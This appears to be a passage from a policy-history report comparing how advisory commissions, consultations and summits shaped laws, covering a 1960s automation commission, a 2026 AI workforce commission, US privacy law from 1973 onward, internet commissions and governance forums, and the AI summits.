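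Support inside the administration seems to have mattered too. Carter's review, which he had ordered himself, got the most concrete response of the five. In 1979 he sent Congress a list of initiatives, although they left out or modified many of the review's proposals. The Commerce Department study got little response after the secretary who had ordered it left office. But a president's interest was not enough. Nixon's staff prepared a technology programme in 1971 that would have cost $1.5 billion in its first year, and the government never carried it out. A president had requested the automation commission and ten agency heads advised it, but it still got no hearings in 1966.

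### Falling unemployment and the Vietnam War

Besides bad advice and poor follow-up, another possible reason for the silence in 1966 is that the problem had faded. Unemployment was about 5.0 percent when Johnson signed the law in August 1964 and 3.8 percent when the report came out, Conversable Economist notes. In his introduction, Bowen credited the fall to the tax cuts and other policies that began in early 1964, expected the war in Vietnam to reduce unemployment further, and noted that people had begun to worry about inflation. The commission kept its main recommendations anyway, arguing that the underlying issues would last for many years.

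The government was partly responsible for the timing. Ten months passed between Johnson's letter and the first meeting, while Congress passed the law and Johnson chose the members, and the commission then worked for about a year. Even a report in late 1964 would probably not have changed the result much, because unemployment was then near 5 percent, only a little above the 4 percent that the Council of Economic Advisers considered normal.

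The war also competed for money with expensive new programmes for jobs and incomes. In 1967 Johnson asked Congress for a tax increase, largely to pay for Vietnam. The programmes' cost alone might have stopped them even if the commission had got its hearings.

Congress created public jobs in 1971, after unemployment had risen again, which suggests that the economy mattered more to that law than the report did. The economy does not explain the income floor in the same way, since Nixon proposed it when unemployment was at its lowest level in years and his concern was the welfare system. Falling unemployment can explain why nobody took up the report in 1966, but not why the Senate rejected the family plan.

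The case counts slightly against the credibility explanation, because a unanimous report from business, labour and civil rights leaders led to so little. Tama could fairly reply that he expects little from an agenda commission with a very broad mandate. The policy window explanation fits the jobs laws better, since they followed a change in the economy five years after the report, but it doesn't show that the report supplied the ideas. Michael had proposed public works in 1962, and the Triple Revolution letter had proposed both public jobs and a guaranteed income before the commission existed.

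### The workforce commission of 2026

The private Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce has much the same subject as its predecessor, but no law created it and it chose its own mandate.

| | Automation commission | Workforce commission |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Congress, at the President's request | The American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute |
| Members | 14, including three union leaders and four company executives | 20 under two co-chairs, including one union leader |
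| Money | Up to $1 million from Congress | Private; the commission invites philanthropic, corporate and individual support |
| Mandate | Study technology and work for the coming decade and recommend specific legal steps | Assess AI's effect on jobs, skills, benefits and earnings, and write policy "playbooks" |
| Output | One report after about a year, with six volumes of studies | Playbooks as it goes, then a final report in 2027 |

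Its co-chairs are Gina Raimondo, a Democrat who was President Joe Biden's Secretary of Commerce, and Paul Ryan, the former Republican Speaker of the House. City Colleges of Chicago lists the 20 commissioners, whom the co-chairs named in September. Most come from universities, foundations, research institutes and charities. The commissioners include the economist Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, and Joshua Bolten, who heads the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives. The only union leader is Claude Cummings Jr. of the Communications Workers, the union Beirne led in 1964. None of the commissioners is listed with a post at a leading AI developer, whereas the automation commission included the chairman of IBM.

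The Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce asks for donations on its homepage but doesn't name its donors there. Raimondo, its co-chair, also leads RAISE US, a nonprofit that works with state governments and companies on the same problem and is more open about its backers. They include the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic and Amazon, according to *Raimondo launches AI project with backing of tech giants* (Chalfant, 2026). PYMNTS reports that Paul Ryan and Brynjolfsson sit on its advisory board. RAISE US is a separate body with its own money, but both co-chairs and one commissioner have ties to a group that AI companies fund. Readers of the commission's advice would want to know this, just as readers in 1966 needed to know about Watson and IBM. Another commissioner, the former congressman Tim Ryan, has worked as a consultant and advocated mainly for the natural gas industry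 and cryptocurrency, according to *Ryan named to bipartisan AI commission* (Morning Journal, 2026).

At the launch in June, before naming any commissioners, both co-chairs of the new commission rejected a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work (Broadband Breakfast, *Up to 50 Million Jobs Could Be Vulnerable to AI*, 2026). Paul Ryan said the commission would look for alternatives that made such a payment unnecessary. The 1966 proposal would have paid only families who could not provide for themselves, and the new commission could still recommend something like it. Still, the automation commission began with a more open question about incomes.

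By early December 2026 the commission had held its launch event and named its members but had apparently not published a playbook. It plans listening sessions, panels of workers and visits to employers, and it hopes to inform presidential platforms and state policy as well as federal law. Releasing advice in stages could avoid the problem of 1966, when a single report arrived after the alarm had passed. But the commission may then publish advice before anyone knows how large AI's effect on jobs will be.

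Raimondo said at Harvard in November that she had "almost no confidence" that the federal government would do anything before a massive crisis, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (2026). She was explaining why she had founded RAISE US, which works mainly through governors and has raised about $750 million. If she is right, the commission's playbooks will have to wait for a crisis, as Hart and Rudman's proposals did, and a law resembling them might come years later or from a state.

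Credit for any such law will be hard to assign because other bodies are working on the same question. In December, the think tank SCSP and the chipmaker NVIDIA published their task force's final report, *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, and a bill before the U.S. Congress would create the Economy of the Future Commission. If several of these bodies recommend the same wage insurance or training grant and a later law includes it, that match will not show which body influenced the law, or whether any did.

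## Three rounds of advice on privacy law

Congress or federal officials asked outsiders for advice on personal data in 1972, 1974 and 2012. The advisers started from much the same principles each time, but the results ranged from a statute within 18 months to a voluntary document that the leading consumer groups refused to help finish. Comparing the three gives some idea of what matters besides the quality of the advice.

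### The 1973 committee and its code

In early 1972 Elliot Richardson, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), set up an advisory committee on computer systems that hold personal data. His department had been considering the Social Security number as a universal identifier, and Richardson had been more enthusiastic about the idea a year earlier, according to *The Privacy Act of 1974* (Zang, 2024). The committee later opposed any universal identifier, so he doesn't seem to have picked its members to endorse a policy he already favoured.

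The HEW committee's July 1973 report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, lists 25 members. They included the Harvard law professor Arthur Miller, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, two state legislators, officials from state welfare and police records agencies, and executives from computing and banking. Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, took over as chairman in early 1973. By their own account, most members did not at first see computer records as an urgent problem, but changed their minds as they heard more than 100 witnesses.

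The committee proposed a "Code of Fair Information Practice" based on five principles. Congress would make the code binding on every automated system of personal data, whether a government agency or a company ran it. Violators would face civil and criminal penalties, and individuals could sue. Bushkin and Schaen (1975), in *History of the Privacy Act of 1974*, matched each principle to a provision of the act that followed. However, Zang's history shows that witnesses had already put similar ideas to Congress:

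| The committee's principle | Earlier proposal to Congress | Provision of the Privacy Act |
|---|---|---|
| No secret record systems | American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), 1971: tell people when somebody compiles a file on them | Agencies publish a yearly notice of each system |
| People can learn what a record contains and how the organisation uses it | Miller, 1967: show citizens their data periodically | People can see and copy their records and ask who has received them |
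| No use for a new purpose without consent | The privacy scholar Alan Westin, 1971: permission for one purpose should not cover others | Agencies need written consent to disclose records for an incompatible purpose |
| People can correct their records | ACLU, 1971: create a procedure for correcting files | Agencies must consider requests to amend records and review refusals |
| Organisations keep data reliable and prevent misuse | Miller, 1967: make anyone who gains access identify himself | Agencies must keep records accurate and secure |

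The five principles are general enough that Congress could have reached them without the committee, so the detailed requirements are better evidence of the committee's influence. The committee wanted organisations to keep data "with such accuracy, completeness, timeliness, and pertinence as is necessary to assure" fair decisions about people. The act requires agencies to keep records "with such accuracy, relevance, timeliness, and completeness as is reasonably necessary to assure" fairness. The committee also listed nine things that a yearly public notice should state, and eight of them have counterparts in the act's list of nine, including the title and address of the person responsible. The drafters probably worked from the committee's text, directly or through an earlier bill.

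### Senator Ervin's hearings and Watergate

Lawmakers acknowledged the advisory committee's influence. *Senate Report No. 93-1183* (1974), in which the Senate Committee on Government Operations explained the bill, reprinted the five principles and stated that the bill's original coverage reflected the advisory committee's recommendations. It also stated that the bill did not rest solely on any one study, and cited several others, including one that Westin had directed for the National Academy of Sciences.

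The bill's main sponsor, Senator Sam Ervin of North Carolina, had worked on the subject for years. A plan for a national data bank was attacked at House hearings in 1966, and Senate hearings followed in 1967 and 1968. Ervin's own subcommittee held hearings in early 1971. Zang argues that privacy advocates agreed by then that people should have some control over data about themselves. In June 1974 the subcommittee published the results of a four-year survey of 858 data banks at 54 federal agencies. Miller had testified at the Senate hearings before he joined the HEW committee, so the committee's ideas came partly from Congress.

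Ervin also chaired the Senate's investigation of Watergate, the political spying scandal and cover-up that forced President Richard Nixon to resign in August 1974. Almost all the witnesses on the privacy bill cited Watergate as a reason to act at once, and the ACLU's representative called it the "symbolic catalyst" of public interest in privacy. The senators replied that the abuses were much older than Watergate. The Army, for example, had watched peaceful protesters and entered information about them in at least four computers.

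Watergate probably explains why Congress acted in 1974, because advocates had wanted much the same law since 1971, but it explains less about the law's content. Ervin introduced the bill in May, the Senate passed it in November, and the House passed its own version in December. With the session about to end, members settled the differences informally, and President Gerald Ford signed the Privacy Act on December 31. Congress needed a ready draft to move that fast, as the policy window explanation would predict.

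Without the committee, Congress would probably still have passed a law giving people some right to see and correct federal records. Ervin had the evidence and the opportunity, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 had already given consumers similar rights over their credit files. The committee seems to have supplied much of the law's detail. It also gave the bill support from inside a Republican administration, and Richardson testified about the committee's findings.

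### What Congress left out in 1974

The bill as introduced covered every public or private organisation that kept personal records, and it let a federal board order violators to stop. The Senate committee limited the coverage to federal agencies and some systems that depended on them, and asked for a study of the rest.

Businesses had objected to the cost of compliance and the lack of hearings on their practices. The ACLU pointed out that the five largest credit companies held files on 54 million people, and that one medical bureau held information on 13 million people for life insurers. But some people who wanted privacy laws also doubted that Congress was ready to regulate companies. Westin thought it impractical to register tens or hundreds of thousands of files, and Richardson suggested that an agency investigate first. The narrowing helped business, but it is not clear evidence of capture.

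The Senate committee replaced the board with a permanent commission that could investigate and issue subpoenas but not give orders, and the final law created only a temporary study commission. This was not a major defeat for the HEW committee, because its code relied on penalties and lawsuits and did not call for a regulator. Miller, however, had suggested an independent body to Congress in 1971. Sweden went further in 1973 by creating a Data Inspection Board with enforcement powers, as did West Germany in 1977 with a federal law that covered companies and created a data protection commissioner.

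The Privacy Act is still in force, but it has broad exemptions for intelligence and law enforcement, and Zang argues that federal courts have severely weakened it. In *Doe v. Chao* (2004), the Supreme Court ruled that people must prove actual damages to collect the act's minimum payment of $1,000. The HEW committee had wanted the law to allow both liquidated damages (sums fixed in advance) and punitive damages.

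### The 1977 commission and its 200 bills

Congress asked the temporary body, the Privacy Protection Study Commission, how far the act's principles should extend to companies and to state and local governments. Its seven members began work in June 1975 under David Linowes, a professor and business executive, with Ware as vice-chairman. They held 60 days of hearings and meetings, heard more than 300 witnesses, and made 162 recommendations in their July 1977 report, *Personal Privacy in an Information Society*.

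The commission chose to make separate proposals for consumer credit, banking, insurance, medical care and other fields instead of proposing a single law for all records, because each field had its own history and practices. This approach suited those differences, but it also meant several bills, each affecting an industry that knew the subject far better than most legislators did.

Members of Congress introduced some 200 bills that drew on the report, according to *Personal Privacy Protection* (Relyea, 2001), a history written for the Congressional Research Service. This is only modest evidence of the report's influence, because more than 100 privacy bills were already before Congress in 1974, before the commission existed, and introducing a bill takes a legislator little effort.

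President Jimmy Carter had a cabinet committee study the recommendations and sent Congress his own proposals on April 2, 1979, 21 months after the report. In his *National Privacy Policy Message to the Congress* (Carter, 1979), he proposed a law covering almost all medical institutions and promised another that would set the first national privacy standards for insurance records. He ruled out any new regulatory structure, although the commission had wanted a permanent privacy body.

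The attempt to regulate medical and insurance records ended in stalemate in the last days of the 96th Congress, in late 1980. Relyea reports that the opposition was strong enough to deter new attempts for several years, but he doesn't name the opponents. They may have included groups that had fought related bills. Businesses had opposed the wider version of the Privacy Act because of its cost, and banks had successfully objected to part of a 1978 law on bank records. A federal agency also opposed the 1978 law. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, won a two-year exemption from it, partly because the agency's objections threatened the whole measure.

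Hospitals and insurers across the country would have had to change how they handled files, while each patient would have gained only a little. States also regulated insurance, and Carter felt he had to promise that his bill would not change that. No scandal comparable to Watergate had turned the public against hospitals or insurers.

Congress also had little time. The House Committee on Ways and Means' *Federal Privacy of Medical Information Act, H.R. 5935* (1980), which summarizes the medical bill as a subcommittee had approved it, is dated September 15, seven weeks before Carter lost the election. Congress had put off most of his other privacy proposals until 1981, and his defeat ended them.

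The Commission on Federal Paperwork, another advisory body, worked over nearly the same period and reported in 1977. In 1980 Congress created the central office for government information that the commission had recommended. That reform reorganised the executive branch and required little of private industry. So the 96th Congress could enact a commission's advice on records, at least where no industry had to pay for it.

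Medical privacy remained unsettled for two more decades. A 1996 health insurance law gave Congress until August 21, 1999, to pass a medical privacy bill (Pew Charitable Trusts, *States, Congress Weigh Medical Privacy Safeguards*, 1999). Congress missed the deadline, and in October 2000 Representative Gary Condit complained that it still had not acted. The health department then issued its own rules, 23 years after the commission's report.

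For most employment records, the commission had relied on employers to adopt good practices voluntarily, and Carter agreed. Linowes later found that more than half of the largest employers did not tell workers what records they kept, and 38 percent had no policy on giving employee records to government agencies, according to *The Persistence of Prying Eyes* in the Los Angeles Times. Some companies had improved since his 1979 survey, but he concluded that Congress should legislate after all.

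### Did the bank records law of 1978 carry out the commission's advice?

Relyea (2004), in *Privacy Protection*, states that the commission's recommendations "were not legislatively implemented". In 2001, however, he wrote that the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 grew out of the commission's concerns. The earlier account is more accurate, although the commission did not start the process that led to the Act.

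In April 1976 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Miller* that bank customers have no constitutional protection for the records their banks keep about them. Members of Congress had been proposing laws on the subject since 1971. According to EPIC's *Right to Financial Privacy Act*, the bill that became the 1978 act dates from June 30, 1977, before the commission sent its report to Carter on July 12. But the commission had taken evidence from banks in April 1976, so its views could have reached the bill's sponsors before the report did. *The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978* (Trubow and Hudson, 1979) finds the commission's influence on the final text obvious and well documented in the House committee's report. Trubow knew the subject from inside the government, having been general counsel to a White House privacy committee.

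The commission wanted banks to release records only through set procedures, and the act requires this when federal agencies ask. Customers usually get notice and at least ten days to object in court. But a customer who objects must first swear to facts showing why the request is improper, often without knowing what the investigation is about. The commission had wanted to give people a legal interest in the records themselves, but Congress gave them something close to a merely procedural right. The commission had warned that such a right would cause delay and expense "while still leading almost inevitably to disclosure".

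The act doesn't apply to state agencies or private parties, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts 20 exceptions that cover nearly all forms of financial surveillance. One provision would have required banks to tell all their customers about their new rights. Citibank estimated that this would require notices for nearly one billion accounts and cost $922 million, and Congress repealed the provision before the act took effect.

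Congress enacted part of the commission's advice on one subject, in weakened form, but did not pass the broader programme for companies' records that the commission had recommended.

One of the commission's smaller proposals was also to limit the use of lie detectors in private employment. Congress banned most private employers from using them in 1988, but because that was eleven years later, it is weak evidence of the commission's influence.

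### The Commerce Department talks

In October 2000 the House voted 250 to 146 for a bill to create another privacy commission, but the bill failed because the procedure required a two-thirds majority. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) led the next large federal effort, which used negotiation instead. Carter had made the NTIA, part of the Commerce Department, the lead agency on most privacy matters in 1979.

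In February 2012 President Barack Obama's administration published a "Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights", which updated the fair information practices for companies, and asked Congress to enact its principles. In the meantime NTIA would bring companies, trade associations and consumer groups together to write voluntary codes applying them. Anyone could attend without an invitation. NTIA chose the topics and ran the meetings, but the participants had to agree on the text. No company had to adopt a code, but if one publicly promised to follow a code and then broke that promise, the Federal Trade Commission could treat this as deception.

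The first talks, on mobile apps, began in July 2012 and a year later produced a draft code for short notices telling people what data an app collected and shared. Talks on facial recognition began in February 2014. Consumer groups wanted companies to get permission before using the technology to identify a stranger by name on a public street. In June 2015 nine groups, including the ACLU, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Consumer Federation of America, walked out together. They said that no company or trade association in the talks would accept even that rule.

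The groups had little reason to stay. Since 2008, Illinois had required companies to get consent before collecting face scans, so a weak national code could have undercut a stronger rule. Companies had little reason to give way because Congress was not close to passing a law that would leave them worse off. The groups' main bargaining power was their endorsement, which they withheld by leaving. In June 2016, the remaining participants finished a set of recommended practices that encouraged companies to be open about how they used facial recognition but did not require consent. Congress did not turn the recommendations or the administration's privacy principles into law.

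Two later bills came closer to a general law. In July 2022 a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. A successor stalled in committee in 2024. The main disputes were over whether federal law should override stronger state laws and whether individuals could sue, a right the HEW committee had proposed in 1973. By early December 2026 Congress had apparently not passed a general privacy law for companies. Federal law protects particular kinds of data, such as health, banking and children's online records, and at least 19 states have passed broader privacy laws.

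### Timing, scope and organised opponents

| | HEW committee | Study commission | Commerce talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Reported during Watergate | Reported three years after Nixon resigned | No comparable scandal about companies |
| Proposed scope | All automated personal data | Separate rules for many industries and for government | Companies that chose to sign up |
| Organised opponents | Businesses, until Congress left most of them out | Probably the industries affected, and some federal agencies | Companies inside the talks |
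| Result | Privacy Act of 1974, for federal agencies | Limited bank records law; medical and insurance bills failed | Voluntary recommendations without consumer groups |

The HEW committee and the study commission, both of which Ware helped to lead, endorsed nearly the same practices with very different results, so the principles explain little of the difference.

Timing explains more, but a crisis seems to help only with laws about whatever caused it. A privacy scandal broke during the Commerce talks too. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended that programme in June 2015, two weeks before the walkout. Watergate and the Snowden disclosures both concerned the government and led to laws that restrained it, but neither produced a general privacy law for companies.

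A bill's scope is hard to separate from organised opposition, because a bill that covers more industries gives more of them a reason to fight it. Congress removed most private organisations from the privacy bill in 1974, when public concern was at its height, and it dropped banks' duty to give notice in 1979. Both times, the provisions that survived mainly restricted federal agencies.

Congress can pass privacy rules for companies when the industry is small and a scandal directly involves it. In 1987 a newspaper published a list of the videos that Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee, had rented. Congress passed the Video Privacy Protection Act the next year. In 1999 a Senate committee spokesman told Pew Charitable Trusts that Americans' video rental records had more federal protection than their medical records.

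## Internet commissions, internet governance forums and AI summits

In October 1998 Congress used one spending law to create two temporary commissions on the internet. One studied taxes on online trade, and the other studied ways to keep pornography from children. Both reported in 2000, and Congress legislated on both subjects soon afterwards.

### The split over internet sales tax

In 1992 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a state could not make a seller collect its sales tax unless the seller had a physical presence there. Buyers still owed the tax, but few paid it, and states feared losing more revenue as shopping moved online. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 left that problem to the Advisory Commission on Electronic Commerce. The act also barred states and cities for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access, or taxes that singled out online trade.

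The act allowed the commission to report only recommendations that two-thirds of its members supported, which meant 13 of 19. In a hearing printed as the House Commerce Committee's *The Report of the Advisory Commission on Electronic Commerce* (2000), Representative John Dingell said Congress had wanted advice it could rely on as a real consensus.

Three members of the commission came from the Clinton administration and eight from state and local government. Executives of AT&T, AOL, Time Warner, MCI WorldCom, Gateway and Charles Schwab held six of the remaining eight seats. The act had also called for local retailers and consumer groups, but neither was really represented, according to the Michael O. Leavitt Center for Politics & Public Service's *Advisory Commission on Electronic Commerce*.

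In March 2000 the business members' plan got 11 votes, two short of the 13 it needed, with one member against and seven abstaining. Only three subjects reached 13 votes: helping poor families get online, protecting privacy when collecting taxes, and opposing tariffs on electronic trade. Members could not agree on sales tax, the main question.

The chairman, Governor James Gilmore of Virginia, sent Congress the majority plan anyway. In their dissent, *Statement Submitted to the Advisory Commission on Electronic Commerce*, the three administration members, Guttentag, Pincus and Novick, complained that his side had changed the rules once 13 votes were out of reach. Dingell said that many members of Congress would have to treat most of the report as if it had never been presented. The Republican chairmen of the committee and its subcommittee congratulated Gilmore and promised to work on enacting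 the proposals. The voting rule gave opponents a reason to dismiss the plan without stopping supporters from using it.

| Majority proposal, 2000 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Extend the ban on taxes that single out online trade for five years | Congress extended it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016 |
| Ban taxes on internet access permanently, including older state taxes | Permanent in 2016; the older taxes had to end by mid-2020 |
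| Ban sales tax on digital goods such as music files and on their physical equivalents | Not enacted |
| Write rules limiting when a state can make an out-of-state seller collect tax | Not enacted; the Supreme Court widened the states' power in 2018 |
| Repeal the 3 percent federal tax on phone calls | Not repealed; the Treasury stopped collecting it on long-distance calls in 2006 |

The first two proposals are less of a success than they look, because Congress had written both bans into law before the commission met, and the administration's members and the commission's minority also wanted to extend them. The House Judiciary Committee's *Internet Nondiscrimination Act of 2000* (2000) does cite the commission's report in support of a five-year extension. The House passed that bill in May 2000, but the Senate did not act on it. The ban lapsed in October 2001, and five weeks later Congress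 revived it for two years. Before that vote, senators voted 57 to 43 to set aside an amendment on sales tax collection (Noto, 2002, *Extending the Internet Tax Moratorium and Related Issues*). Congress temporarily extended the ban eight times before making it permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act*.

The losing side's plan arguably came closer to the eventual law on sales tax. Governor Michael Leavitt of Utah and at least seven other members wanted states to simplify their sales taxes in return for the right to make distant sellers collect them. The Leavitt Center credits this plan with starting the Streamlined Sales Tax project, under which more than 20 states adopted common rules. The Supreme Court dropped the physical-presence requirement in *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018). It listed South Dakota's adoption of the common rules among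 the features that kept the state's tax from burdening sellers too heavily.

The commission probably deserves little credit for this. The centre is named after Leavitt, and state governors were already promoting a streamlined system in January 2000, two months before the final votes. *After the Net Tax Commission* (Thierer, 2000) cites a published debate about the system from that month.

### Filters in schools and libraries

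The Commission on Online Child Protection had 16 members from industry and three from federal agencies. It scored each way of protecting children on effectiveness, ease of access, cost, and effects on privacy and free speech. In October 2000 it concluded that no single method would work. *Congressional Commission Report on Children's Online Protection* (International Information Programs, 2000) reproduces its recommendations, which included public education, independent testing of filters, more prosecutions under existing obscenity laws and voluntary steps by industry. The commission did not recommend mandatory filters. According to the ACLU (2000), its chairman told the Wall Street Journal that even the most conservative members had not wanted them. The ACLU urged Congress to follow the commission's advice.

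Two months later President Bill Clinton signed the Children's Internet Protection Act, which Congress had included in a $450 billion spending bill. Clinton had opposed mandatory filters, according to the Student Press Law Center's *Lawmakers force schools to filter internet* (2000). The act requires schools and libraries that take certain federal technology money to block obscene images and child pornography on their computers, as well as images "harmful to minors" when children are using the computers.

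The commission reported too late to have much chance of stopping the act. The Senate Commerce Committee had sent a filtering bill to the full Senate 14 months before the report came out (*Children's Internet Protection Act*, 1999). In June 2000 senators backed a filtering requirement by 95 votes to 3, according to Funds for Learning. The act does follow the commission's advice in requiring schools and libraries to adopt internet safety policies and in ordering a federal review of whether filters meet schools' needs. But one senator had already proposed compulsory policies, and about 90 percent of schools had similar ones in 1999, according to figures quoted in Smith's *Internet—Protecting Children from Unsuitable Material and Sexual Predators* (2005).

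The filtering law has lasted. The Supreme Court upheld it by 6 to 3 in 2003, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia recounts.

The commission had more effect in court. The 1998 act that created it also required commercial websites to check visitors' ages before showing them material harmful to minors, and judges blocked that requirement before anyone could enforce it. In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to keep the block in place, partly because filters seemed likely to work better and restrict less speech. The Court relied on the commission's scores, which were 7.4 and 6.5 for two kinds of filter and 5.9 and 5.5 for two kinds of age check. The report therefore has a documented link to a change in the law, but that change helped defeat the act that created the commission. A search of statutes for the commission's recommendations would miss this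 link.

### The United Nations working group and its forum

Governments at a 2003 United Nations summit in Geneva disagreed about who should run the internet. They asked the Secretary-General to appoint a working group to prepare for a second summit in Tunis in November 2005. The group's 40 members came from governments, companies and civil society, took part as equals, and met four times between November 2004 and June 2005.

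The Working Group on Internet Governance (2005) agreed to define internet governance as the development and application of "shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures, and programmes" by governments, companies and civil society "in their respective roles". The Tunis summit adopted this definition almost word for word. The wording is distinctive enough to be good evidence that the group influenced the summit, although much of it was not new. The political scientist Stephen Krasner had defined international regimes in 1982 as sets of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures.

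The members could not agree on who should oversee the system. One of their main complaints was that only the United States government authorised changes to the root zone file, the master list of top-level domains such as .com. They offered four models instead of recommending one. According to the United Nations summary of the report, under one model no oversight organisation was needed. The members did agree that there was no place where everyone could discuss internet policy, and they proposed a forum for this.

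The Tunis summit set up the Internet Governance Forum, which first met in 2006. Governments agreed that it would have no oversight role and make no binding decisions. They accepted the part of the advice that did not reduce anyone's power and left the dispute over control unresolved.

Governments nevertheless renewed the forum's mandate for five years in 2010 and for ten in 2015. On December 17, 2025, after another review, they made it a permanent UN forum in the General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025). In the same resolution, they reaffirmed the 2005 definition, promised continued staff and asked the Secretary-General to propose sustainable funding. No government asked for a vote, although several criticised the text, according to CircleID's *WSIS+20 a small light of hope in a darkening political landscape*. The next high-level review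 is due in 2035.

More than 170 national, regional and youth forums have copied the model. Some participants write laws in their own countries, so the forum may well have influenced some statutes, but the resolution does not identify any. It calls on UN bodies to take the forum's results into account, but does not require governments to do so. The case shows that an institution can last without changing much law, and it may last longer because it threatens nobody.

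The United Nations is now using a similar design for AI. The 2025 resolution welcomes a Global Dialogue on AI Governance among governments and others, and notes work to set up an independent scientific panel.

### NETmundial and Brazil's internet law

Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, signed the country's main internet law, the Marco Civil da Internet, on April 23, 2014, the opening day of NETmundial, a two-day meeting in São Paulo on the future of internet governance. She had called the meeting after Edward Snowden's disclosures showed that American agencies had spied on her and on Brazil's state oil company. Because she signed the law on stage, the meeting can easily seem responsible for it.

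The law was drafted years before the meeting. In 2007 the law professor Ronaldo Lemos argued in a newspaper that Brazil should define internet users' civil rights before it made more online conduct a crime. In 2009 the Justice Ministry and a law school in Rio de Janeiro opened a draft to public comment online. The government sent the bill to Congress in August 2011, where it stalled, largely because telephone companies opposed its net neutrality rule, which required them to treat all data equally.

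After Snowden's disclosures, Rousseff put the bill under an urgency procedure in September 2013, which blocked other business in the lower house until deputies voted. She also wanted the power to make foreign companies store Brazilians' data in Brazil, but the government dropped that demand to get the bill passed. The lower house approved it on March 25, 2014, and the Senate on April 22.

The meeting adopted its closing statement on April 24, a day after Rousseff signed the law, so the statement could not have shaped the law's text. The two documents also differ on net neutrality, the most disputed point. The law requires it, while the participants in São Paulo could not agree on it and listed it for further discussion.

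But the meeting did affect the timing. Senators had less than a month with the bill, and some in the opposition complained about the rush. Any amendment would have sent the bill back to the lower house, and Rousseff would have had nothing to sign at the opening. The deadline may have kept changes out of the final text.

So the law owes a good deal to an organised consultation, the one that began in 2009, which had a draft, a ministry willing to sponsor it, and two years before the bill went to Congress. The law is still in force, but in June 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court weakened one of its main provisions, which had generally made platforms liable for users' posts only if they ignored a court order to remove them.

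### The handover of the naming functions

ICANN, a nonprofit in California, coordinates internet names and addresses. Until 2016 it ran the central registries under a contract with NTIA, the US agency that led the 2012 privacy talks. The contract gave the United States the special role that the UN working group had criticised.

In March 2014 NTIA announced that it would give up the role if the internet community could design a replacement. One condition was that no government or intergovernmental body could take over. Working groups of engineers, companies, officials and activists spent two years drafting a plan. Their plan would move the work to a new affiliate of ICANN and give ICANN's community the power to remove its directors and reject its budget. ICANN wrote these powers into its bylaws, NTIA accepted the plan, and the contract expired at the end of September 2016.

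Congress never passed a law approving the handover, and for a time it barred NTIA from spending money on giving up the role. In 2015 the House passed a bill to give Congress time to review the plan, but the Senate did not take it up. Some senators tried and failed to renew the spending ban in 2016. Four states asked a federal judge in Texas to stop the handover, and he refused.

The working groups clearly shaped the result, because their drafts became ICANN's rules. It is more doubtful that they caused the handover, since the United States had planned since 1998 to leave the naming system to private management, originally by 2000, and Snowden's disclosures had made its special role harder to defend. The advice took effect quickly because the agency that asked for it could carry it out by letting a contract lapse. A government that wants to restrict private companies usually has no comparably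 quick method.

### What the AI summits have produced

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, inviting governments, leading developers and some researchers to discuss the risks of the most capable models. Three more summits followed, and the subject broadened from safety to include investment and development.

| Summit | Declaration | Company pledges | New bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
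| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Several developers agreed to let governments test new models | Britain's AI Safety Institute; an international scientific report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU | 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks that set limits on severe risks | A planned network of national safety institutes |
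| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, without the United States or Britain | No comparable joint pledge on severe risks | Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI with $400 million at the start |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | Voluntary pledges to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages | Voluntary platforms for sharing AI tools |

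All the declarations and pledges from the AI summits are voluntary. The AI safety institutes are the most concrete result, because they employ people who test models. Britain and the United States set theirs up without a statute, which made them quick to create and easy to change. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a mission less focused on safety.

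A statute with a documented link to an AI summit is hard to find. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but the European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament had backed rules for general-purpose models five months before the Bletchley summit. South Korea's basic law on AI is a better candidate. The legislature passed it in December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, and it provides for a safety institute that the president had promised around the time of the summit. But a committee had approved an earlier version in February 2023, before any summit. The Seoul summit may have influenced the provision on the institute, but it probably wasn't the reason South Korea has an AI law.

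France opened a smaller agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on November 9, 2026. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. By early December, it was too soon for any statute to have followed from it.

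### Do such meetings set norms that laws adopt later?

Defenders of these meetings say that the meetings set norms for how responsible governments and companies behave, and that national laws adopt these norms later. They therefore think a year or two is too soon to look for statutes. This argument can't be tested if any later law on the same subject counts as a success. A convincing case would need a norm that predates the law, a similarity in wording or requirements that is unlikely to be a coincidence, and some sign that the lawmakers knew of the norm.

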